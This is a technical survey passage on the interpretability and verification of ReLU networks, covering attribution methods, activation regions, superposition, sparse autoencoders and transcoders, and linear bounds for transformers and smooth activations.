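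This is called saturation. The coefficients are correct, because a small change to either input has no effect. But someone who asks why y is 1 probably wants to know why it isn't 0, and the coefficients don't explain that.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, answers that question by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each component of the average by the difference between the input and the baseline in that coordinate. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. On the line from the origin to (0.8, 0.1), the gradient is (2, 0) for the first 62.5% of the way, until x1 = 0.5, and zero after that. The average is (1.25, 0), so x1 gets 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 and x2 gets 0.

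Software usually estimates the average from sample points. Ten evenly spaced points, starting at the origin, give 0.96 for x1 instead of 1.0. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to compute the exact value for a ReLU network. Their method goes through the layers in order and finds every point on the line where a unit switches. A pre-activation that changes steadily from q to r reaches zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way. In the example, z3 goes from −1 to 0.6, so it reaches zero at 1/1.6 = 0.625 of the way. The gradient is constant between switches, so one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length, gives the exact average. This often takes seconds, even for networks with over 60,000 units.

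On three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, the usual estimates of the attributions had an average relative error of 25% to 45%. Sotoudeh and Thakur had used enough sample points for the attributions to add up to roughly the right total, so a correct total does not show that the individual attributions are right. A better rule for combining the sample points gave more accurate results with fewer points.

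Even an exact calculation depends on the baseline and the path. With the baseline (0.6, 0), where y is also 1, both attributions at (0.8, 0.1) are zero. If we start from the origin but change x2 first and then x1, x2 gets 0.1 and x1 gets 0.9. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that all paths give the same attributions for a linear function, and shows that the attributions can depend on the path for a nonlinear one. It applies integrated gradients to pairs of ranked items, using one item as the baseline for the other. This at least ties the baseline to the specific question of why one item ranks above the other.

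Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, studied methods that meet three common requirements:

- the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline's output
- an input that never affects the output gets zero
- the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions

They proved that, under a further continuity condition, every such method stays close to gradient times input if the function has little curvature. This is not much help for an input like (0.8, 0.1), because a ReLU network bends sharply at its boundaries. Rounding off a corner makes its curvature finite, but as the rounding gets smaller, both the curvature and the bound on the difference between the methods grow without limit.

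Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the first two requirements too restrictive and keep only the third. In one version of their framework, the attribution of an input is the average output when that input is fixed and all the others vary. At (0.8, 0.1) in the example's square, x1 gets an attribution of 1, because y is 1 whenever x1 is at least 0.5, and x2 gets 0.38. These attributions depend on many regions instead of one, but no longer add up to the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive exact formulas for such attributions in deep ReLU networks.

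### Small regions and merging

A local formula may apply to very few inputs other than the one it explains. Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that contained training data in several small networks. The last column of the table shows the percentage of these regions that contained only one example or only examples with the same outcome.

| Data | Hidden units | Training examples | Regions with data | One example or outcome |
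|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in two rings | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| House prices in Boston | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit records | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The credit network has almost as many formulas as training examples. Each formula is exact for its applicant, but it doesn't guarantee that the network treats similar applicants similarly. A region with a single example isn't necessarily narrow, though, because 7,900 examples are spread very thinly over 35 inputs. The distance from an applicant to the region's nearest boundary measures more directly how far the formula holds.

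Sudjianto and colleagues respond by merging regions that lie close together and have similar coefficients. Their method then adds small groups to the nearest large one and fits a new linear model to each group. They measured accuracy by the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the credit data, merging left an average of 1.55 groups, and the merged model scored 0.805, against 0.800 for the network. On the two rings, merging lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.872.

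Merging therefore did not reduce accuracy on the credit data, but Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that logistic regression would have been sufficient there anyway. Merging did reduce accuracy on the rings, where the boundary between the classes is curved. In both cases the coefficients describe the newly fitted models, so they no longer explain the original network exactly, which was the main advantage over LIME.

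Merging was most informative on a set of home loans. A network with ten hidden units had 62 regions, and merging reduced them to three while slightly improving accuracy on the test data. For most loans, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house mattered most. In a group where 90% of borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether they were already behind on their payments. In a group with few defaults, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. A single linear model would not have shown these differences.

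*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) reports similar redundancy in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Grouping the local formulas kept much of the accuracy, but Sattelberg and colleagues did not consider the method ready for simplifying networks in practice.

### Neighbouring formulas and manipulated explanations

Two nearly identical inputs can have the same output but very different explanations. The table shows two such inputs on either side of the boundary x1 = x2 in the example network. The last column gives the gradient averaged over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input.

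| Input | y | Gradient | Gradient times input | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.19) | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (1.52, 0.47) |
| (0.19, 0.21) | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0.19, 0.21) | (1.44, 0.55) |

*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the formulas of adjacent regions differ by a single unit's term. That term's coefficients can be large, so the gradient can jump even though the output is continuous. Integrated gradients from the origin has the same problem here, because the line from the origin to each of these inputs stays within one region and the attributions are therefore the same as for gradient times input.

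Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, exploited this in a large image classifier, VGG-16. They slightly altered one photograph in each pair so that its explanation looked like the other's, for example giving a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. An ordinary gradient search cannot do this because tiny changes to the image within a region leave the gradient unchanged. They therefore replaced ReLU with a sharp version of softplus during the search, then tested the altered images on the original network.

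They tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and their explanations closely matched the targets. The classifications never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks.

The gradient at an altered image is still the network's true gradient there, so computing it exactly does not prevent the manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the explanation. One way is to average the gradient over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image, as in the last column of the table. Another is to keep the network for its predictions but compute the explanation with a softer softplus in place of ReLU, which takes only one gradient calculation. They proved that the softer the softplus, the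 less the direction of the gradient can change over a given distance between inputs with the same output. In their tests, smoothing recovered the original explanations. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but this is much harder. The smoothed explanation is also no longer exact, because it is not the gradient of the network itself.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a developer can also manipulate explanations by retraining the network. Real data often occupy only a small part of the input space, so training can change the gradient in directions that lead away from the data without changing the output on the data. If x2 is always half of x1 in the example network's data, we can add 4x2 − 2x1 to the output without changing any prediction on those data. This changes the formula in region 110 from 2x1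 to 4x2, which moves all the credit from x1 to x2. Smoothing does not help, because averaging leaves the coefficients of a linear term unchanged. Even an ordinary linear model has this problem when its inputs are closely related, so the second premise of the argument requires inputs that can vary independently.

### Using the region as part of the explanation

The boundaries of a region contain information that the coefficients lack. At (0.8, 0.1) the gradient is zero, but the nearest boundary where the output's formula changes is x1 = 0.5, so x1 has to fall below 0.5 before y can drop.

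Woods and colleagues explain why a network made a decision by listing the inequalities that bound the input's region and those that make the chosen output the highest. They then remove every inequality that follows from the rest and call the result minimally complete. This takes about one linear program per unit, which is much less computation than their search for why the network did not give another answer, but both methods are untested.

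The example network shows that such a list can still contain irrelevant conditions. Suppose a system acts whenever y is at least 0.9. At (0.2, 0.9) the pattern is 101, and after we remove the redundant inequality x1 + x2 > 0, the explanation is

- x1 + x2 > 1
- x1 ≤ x2

The second condition is needed to describe the region but not to explain the decision, because y = 1 on both sides of the line x1 = x2 whenever x1 + x2 is greater than 1. The list of conditions is minimal for the region, but a minimal explanation of the output would have to combine regions.

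The list can also be hard to read because it may contain one inequality for every unit, each usually involving every input. Woods and colleagues suggest giving the corners of the region or the range of each input instead. Either is shorter for a controller with a few inputs, but listing the corners becomes impractical with many inputs, since a box in D dimensions has 2^D corners. They also suggest training networks with many zero weights, so that each inequality involves fewer inputs.

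*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) also uses local formulas. It restricts a network to the units that one input activates and uses the resulting linear model to approximate the network's behaviour for that input.

### Coefficients on pixels

In the home loan network, each coefficient applies to a named quantity, such as a credit score, so the bank can check whether the coefficient's sign makes sense. A coefficient on one pixel of a photograph means very little by itself.

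Chu and colleagues displayed the coefficients as images. For the network that distinguished boots from bags, the large coefficients formed recognisable areas, such as the ankle and heel of a boot. For coats and pullovers, the coefficients were cluttered. They then trained the network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and pushed many of them to zero. The coefficients now highlighted the collar and chest of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, while accuracy on the test images fell from 86.8% to 86.7%.

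These images also helped explain mistakes. The network classified one coat as a pullover because the coat's scattered pattern overlapped more with the pixels that counted towards "pullover" than with those that counted towards "coat".

This works well partly because the clothes are centred and about the same size, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of a garment. In ordinary photographs, objects vary in position and size. The coefficients for a photograph of a dog may still highlight the dog, but they do not show whether the network responded to its shape, fur or colour.

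## Regions, features and what the nonlinearity does in a trained network

To find out whether a network recognised a dog by its fur or its shape, we need to explain its output in terms of something larger than pixels. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents internally, and they disagree about where in the network to look for features. The main candidates are single units, directions in the space of unit outputs, and groups of activation regions.

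### Single units, directions and groups of regions

Some units respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A unit in the language model GPT-2 responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

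A direction is a weighted combination of units. Suppose a dog nose sets units 1 and 2 to 1, and a metal pole sets units 1 and 3 to 1. Unit 1 has the same value for both, but the sum of units 1 and 2 is 2 for the nose and 1 for the pole. If features are directions, the direction of a layer's output shows which feature is present, and the length of the output shows how strongly it is present.

In a ReLU network with biases, scaling a layer's outputs can switch later units on or off and so change which features those units represent. When Black and colleagues scaled up the outputs of a hidden layer in InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah.

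### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed groups of neighbouring regions as the basic building block, a view they called the polytope lens. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one unit, so their formulas are usually similar unless that unit has large weights. A network can treat two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby regions of a hidden layer's output space. Black and colleagues identify these regions by the activation pattern of the later layers, which they call a spline code.

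They made three predictions:

- A polysemantic direction passes through several groups of regions, and each group has a single meaning.
- Boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- When we scale a layer's outputs up or down, the classifier's answer changes where boundaries are dense.

To test the prediction about meaning, they ran a clustering algorithm on the hidden-layer outputs of InceptionV1 and a small version of GPT-2. Most clusters had a single meaning, such as one type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. They then clustered the GPT-2 codes alone, which record only whether each unit is on or off. This also grouped similar examples, such as different terms for the patients in a medical trial. GPT-2 uses GELU instead of ReLU, so its regions are only approximate.

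These results are weak evidence that regions are better units of meaning than directions, because, as Black and colleagues point out, any network whose output changes gradually should give nearby points similar meanings. They also searched one GPT-2 layer for 64 directions that together account for its outputs. These directions also appeared largely to have single meanings, so some directions keep their meaning across many regions.

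They tested the prediction about boundary density on InceptionV1. For each pair of images, they counted the units whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two hidden-layer outputs, because images of different classes lie farther apart and would differ in more units anyway. The density was higher between classes than within them, and the gap was larger in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10^−46).

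The evidence only partly supported the prediction about scaling. When Black and colleagues scaled a layer's outputs down, they found a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway to the origin. When they scaled the outputs up, boundaries became rarer, but the classifier's answer still changed many times.

Multiplying a layer's outputs by an increasing factor c moves them along a straight line, so each unit in the next layer switches on or off at most once, and the pattern of active units stops changing once c is large enough. The class scores can still change order within one region. For example, if two scores are 3 + c and 1 + 2c, the second becomes higher when c passes 2, even though no unit switches.

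Black and colleagues were unsure whether the benefits of the polytope lens outweigh its drawbacks. It replaces directions that apply everywhere with directions that apply only locally, and it has not yet produced a description in terms of features that we can understand one at a time. Clusters don't provide such a description because each input belongs to only one cluster. If 20 features can each be present or absent, describing every combination could take 2^20 clusters, or about a million, but only 20 directions.

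### How ReLU separates overlapping features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions and explains polysemantic units by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only n directions can all be perpendicular to each other in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others that overlap with it seem slightly present too.

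Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. In the smallest case, the network stores two features in one number, h, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Then h = x1 − x2, and the two output units have pre-activations h and −h.

| Features | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
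| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If only one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, and the input (1, 1) cannot be recovered. Without the ReLU, the squared error would be x1² + x2², the same as always outputting (0, 0).

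How well superposition works depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when present is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the expected squared error with superposition is p²/3. If the network stored only one feature and always output the average value of the other, the error would be p/3 − p²/4. Superposition is therefore better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003.

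Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in trained networks. Their networks had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When all five features were always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

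In a pentagon of vectors of length 1, a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the pre-activations of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two. ReLU removes the negative interference. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive interference too, but also lowers the feature's own output from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors and a correspondingly larger bias can restore that output to 1, but a feature with value 0.5 still comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as 0.

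Regions and features are two ways to describe the same ReLUs. In the smallest case, the boundary between the activation regions is the line x1 = x2, which separates inputs where feature 1 is stronger from inputs where feature 2 is. If ReLU filters out nearly all interference in practice, we can ignore the regions and describe the network by its directions. Black and colleagues object that every combination of features produces its own interference, so we often have to calculate which units are active. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

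### ReLU in sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, we need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to write a layer's output x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one direction, and f contains the strength of each. The vector f often has at least 32 times as many entries as x. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. As in the toy model, the ReLU with a negative bias keeps an entry of f at zero unless x matches its direction well enough, which removes weak matches caused by interference.

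The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are present. If x is exactly 2 times a direction of length 1, the best strength f minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. A newer activation function, JumpReLU, returns z unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. With θ = 1, a pre-activation of 1.1 stays 1.1, while a ReLU with a bias of −1 would reduce it to 0.1. The autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) learn the threshold during training. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes the benefit as fewer false positives. A JumpReLU autoencoder is still piecewise affine, but its output can jump where an entry of f crosses its threshold. Another variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries.

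An autoencoder describes a layer's output but not how the layer computed it. Transcoders are meant to describe the computation in the MLP layers of language models, which are ordinary networks with one hidden layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a much wider ReLU network, also with one hidden layer, trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input with few units active at once. In effect, the transcoder replaces a compact layer with a larger piecewise linear one that should be easier to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ReLU transcoders with 163,840 hidden units to study the Qwen-3 language models.

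### How well these tools find features

These tools are hard to test because nobody knows a language model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct list length and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Yet all four accounted for 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction does not show that the directions are right.

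Another experiment trained autoencoders on the activations of real language models while keeping each decoder direction close to its random starting value. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of whether a language model could describe what each entry responds to, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts through the entries, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

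However, the limit on the directions was fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a perpendicular component of up to 60% of the vector's length. With fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of autoencoders.

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders did no better than logistic regression at detecting 113 concepts in a model's internal values. The same year, Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values learned mostly different features.

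Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose units can serve as the reference for judging learned directions. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU units but keeps only the eight largest outputs, which makes the units much easier to interpret. They then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the learned directions with the vectors that the layer's units add to its output. The average cosine with the closest learned direction was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder had the same structure, width and number of active units as the layer it imitated, so 0.709 may be optimistic for ordinary models. *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable to autoencoders or modestly better in an image generator, but could compare only sparsity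 and reconstruction error.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many transcoder features were near copies of single units in the original model, with closely matching input and output weights. In the later layers, these copies often accounted for more than half of all feature activity.

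They also compared the transcoder's slopes with those of the original layer. At any input, an MLP layer has a matrix of derivatives, which for a ReLU network is the matrix in the local linear formula. In one layer they studied closely, the transcoder's matrix had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the original layer's. The near copies alone reached the same value, and all other features together reached 0.05. A function can match another's values closely and still have the wrong slopes. For example, a staircase with tiny steps stays very close to the line y = x, but its slope is zero almost everywhere.

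When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with 32,000 features from a different random start, about 9,800 features reappeared, and 7,600 of these were near copies of original units. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, of which only 10,500 were near copies. They conclude that the near copies may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the original units, but the larger transcoder also found more than 11,000 stable features that are not near copies of any single unit.

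As a result, single units are now a more plausible building block, at least when they are strongly active. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones were more mixed. Transcoders were still better at detecting specific word pairs. For 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the pair itself, which single units almost never did. In one model, three polysemantic units were active where the model had to produce the word "red", and transcoder features that combined two to four units represented "red" more cleanly.

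### An explanation that covers many ReLUs at once

Knowing the features before and after a layer does not explain how its ReLUs turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units. The network adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, giving the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Its attention is fixed, so the ReLUs are its only nonlinearity.

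Earlier work had shown that such a network places each number n on a circle at the angle kn, where the frequency k is a multiple of 2π/59. Adding 59 to n then leads back to the same point. For each of a few frequencies, the calculation has three steps:

1. The network averages the points for a and b. The average has the coordinates cos(k(a + b)/2) and sin(k(a + b)/2), both multiplied by cos(k(a − b)/2).
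2. The ReLU layer doubles the angle from k(a + b)/2 to k(a + b).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

Researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues found the mechanism in the weights. Each unit has a phase φ. Leaving out the common factor from the first step, its pre-activation is proportional to cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ), and its weight towards the answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all units approximates an integral:

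∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. For a + b = c = 0 the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced units would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693.

ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 part integrates to zero, so the doubling comes entirely from the nonlinear part, |z|/2. Without the ReLU, the result would be zero for every a, b and c.

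Yip and colleagues used this explanation to prove a bound on the layer's error. The curve for the absolute-value part never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the error of each rectangle has a limit that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. One pass through the units then bounds the total error for all inputs, whereas running the layer on every input would mean checking 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The calculation also allows for weights whose phases are not exactly 2φ.

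For the four main frequencies of the network studied most closely, the error bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because they don't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling.

The proof shows that the main component of the layer stays within these limits of the integral on every input, but not that the network always adds correctly. The integral also leaves out the units' weaker response at twice their main frequency. For some pairs, the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) from the first step is close to zero, so the scores at the main frequency barely distinguish the answers. The weaker response helps the correct answer for exactly those pairs.

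Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting values. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of the frequencies in these 100 networks, 82% had actual errors below 10%. For those, the median error bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

Periodic patterns also appear in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model with 8 billion parameters. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in this model to 28 units in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely match these units, and removing the contributions of those features lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This experiment shows that the units matter for addition, but it does not bound the error over all inputs.

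## Networks that are only partly piecewise linear

Attention in an ordinary language model depends on the input, unlike in the network that adds modulo 59, and many models use a smooth function in place of ReLU. Much of the theory above therefore applies at best to single layers of such a model, not to the whole model.

### Activation functions in language models

The original transformer used ReLU. Many later models switched to smoother functions, which gave slightly faster training and slightly better accuracy. According to *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023), OPT used ReLU, Falcon and MPT used GELU, and Llama and PaLM used SiLU, which is z times the sigmoid of z.

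The function z·σ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid, is SiLU when β = 1, is close to GELU when β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. It differs from ReLU by at most about 0.28/β. But however large β is, the curve has no exactly straight piece, so a network that uses it has no activation regions.

Llama and PaLM use SiLU in a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums, z and v, and outputs v·SiLU(z). Replacing SiLU with ReLU would not make the unit piecewise linear, because where z is positive the output would be v·z, a product of two affine functions of the input. If both sums equal x, the unit with ReLU outputs x² for positive x, as does squared ReLU, another activation function.

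| Hidden unit | Formula | Within one activation region |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | affine |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | quadratic |
| ReLU with a gate | v·max(0, z) | quadratic |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | no regions, curved |
| SwiGLU | v·z·σ(z) | no regions, curved |

A piecewise quadratic layer still has one exact formula for each pattern, but stacking such layers soon makes the formulas unmanageable. The degree can double with every layer, to four in the second and eight in the third. The boundaries also curve from the second layer on, because a unit in the second layer switches where a quadratic function of the input equals zero.

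### Why a transformer with ReLU is still not piecewise linear

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The MLP layers process each token separately, and attention moves information between tokens. Attention first computes three lists for each token with linear maps: a query, a key and a value. It then calculates the output for a token in three steps:

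1. Multiply the token's query with the key of every token, entry by entry, and add up the products. Divided by a constant, these sums are the scores.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The function that does this, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. Average the values of all tokens with these weights.

The first and third steps multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and the second uses exponentials and a division. None of these operations is piecewise linear.

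Take two tokens that consist of one number each, x1 and x2, and let the query, key and value of each token equal that number. The first token's scores are x1² and x1x2, and its output is

o = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, with w = 1/(1 + e^(x1x2 − x1²))

At (1, 0) the output is 0.731, and at (2, 0) it is 1.964, or 2.7 times as much. A ReLU network without biases would give exactly twice as much.

Normalisation can also prevent a network from being piecewise linear. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to the vector's length. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean first. Dividing (3, 4) and (3, 0) by their lengths gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). An affine function with these outputs would take the midpoint of the inputs, (3, 2), to (0.8, 0.4), but dividing (3, 2) by its length gives about (0.83, 0.55). Batch normalisation avoids this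 problem after training because it then divides by a stored constant.

### What remains exact

An MLP layer with plain ReLUs is still an exactly piecewise linear function of its own input. We can compute its local matrix, list its regions and compare it with a transcoder, as in the previous section.

In the network's input space, however, the regions no longer have a simple shape. Suppose the layers before a unit multiply x1 by x2, and the unit is active when the product exceeds 1/4. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit is active in two separate areas with curved edges, one around (1, 1) and the other around (−1, −1). It is inactive at (0, 0), the midpoint of those two points, so the set of inputs that activate it is not convex, and no list of linear inequalities describes it.

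Freezing the attention weights and the divisors at their values for one input makes a transformer with plain ReLUs piecewise linear, because only affine maps and ReLUs remain. The frozen network gives the correct output at that input, but unlike the local formula of a ReLU network, it is generally wrong after even a tiny change to the input. In the two-token example at (1, 0), freezing w gives coefficients of 0.731 for x1 and 0.269 for x2. The true gradient is (1.124, 0.072), because changing either number also changes the weights. If x1 rises to 1.1, the true output is 0.847, while the frozen formula gives 0.804.

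Exact verification by linear programs fails for the same reason. Fixing each ReLU in a transformer as active or inactive still leaves products and exponentials, so the remaining problem is not linear. Mixed-integer programs have a similar limit. Akinwande and colleagues note that using them restricts network controllers to those whose activation functions the programs can represent exactly.

### Linear bounds for smooth functions

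Backward substitution only needs a line above each nonlinear function and a line below it, and smooth functions have such lines too. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, derive them for GELU. When the range of z includes both signs, the upper line connects the two ends of the curve, and the lower line is a tangent. For z between −2 and 2, this gives

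0.5z ≤ GELU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.96

where the lower line touches the curve at zero. Other tangents are valid too, so gradient descent can choose the point of contact, just as α-CROWN chooses the slope for a ReLU.

Splitting the range at zero would remove the error for a ReLU completely. For GELU it only reduces the error. Between 0 and 2, we can use

0.97z − 0.16 ≤ GELU(z) ≤ 0.98z

The gap between the lines is now at most 0.18 instead of 0.96. Further splits shrink the gap roughly in proportion to the square of the range's width, but never to zero. Splitting a smooth function therefore has no point at which it must end, unlike branch and bound on a ReLU network, which ends at the latest when every unit is fixed.

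Zero is also not always the best place to split. For many ranges, GenBaB (Shi and colleagues) calculates in advance which split point leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines, and stores these points in a table. To choose which unit to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. For this estimate, it recomputes the lines only for the functions right after the split, and uses stored linear bounds to carry the bounds from there back to the input.

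Shi and colleagues tested both ideas on CIFAR-10 photographs, where each pixel could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The table shows how many properties out of 100 were proved for networks with four layers of 100 units. Simple splitting always cuts a range in the middle and chooses units with an adapted version of BaBSR.

| Activation function | No splits | Simple splitting | With the new choice of unit | With the table of split points too |
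|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |

Akinwande and colleagues bound functions of several variables as a whole, for systems in which a network controls a machine. They enclose the function between two piecewise linear surfaces over a grid. They then need to check only the grid points to place an affine bound with any chosen slope above or below these surfaces, because the difference between a piecewise linear function and an affine one is always largest and smallest at a corner.

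### Bounds for attention

Attention requires bounds for products. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, (1 + x)(1 − y) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≤ x − y + 1

Swapping x and y gives a second upper bound, y − x + 1. At x = 1 and y = −1, where the product is −1, the first bound is 3 and the second is exact. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first is exact and the second is 3. Taking the smaller of the two at each point gives the better bound, but the result is not a plane.

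Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write this minimum with a ReLU:

xy ≤ x − y + 1 − ReLU(2(x − y))

Liu and colleagues then replace the ReLU with its lower line of slope α. The result is the first plane when α = 0, the second when α = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. An older method for transformers always used the first plane. Liu and colleagues choose α either by the area rule for ReLUs or by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues had already introduced the same adjustable mixture in 2024, without deriving it from ReLU.

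If each softmax score can lie anywhere in its own range, the weighted average of the values is largest when the tokens with values above that average have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. This is because raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. For example, if the values are 3, 1 and 0 and each score lies between −1 and 1, the maximum is 2.47, reached when the first score is 1 and the others are −1. Raising the second score to 1 as well lowers the average to 1.87.

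Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that this reduces the search to one candidate per possible cut-off in the sorted list of values. For 1,000 tokens there are about 1,000 candidates instead of 2^1000 combinations of limits. They also prove that no sound method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give tighter bounds. The scores for one token depend on each other because they share its query, so a method that tracks this dependence could still improve the bounds. In tests on small attention models for images, the method matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

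### Which transformers have been verified

Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on four vision transformers with one or two layers, which contain products, divisions, squares, square roots and exponentials as well as ReLUs. The questions again allowed changes of 1/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues removed those that plain CROWN could solve or for which an attack found a counterexample.

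| Layers | Attention heads | Questions | Proved without splits | Splits on ReLUs only | Splits on all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
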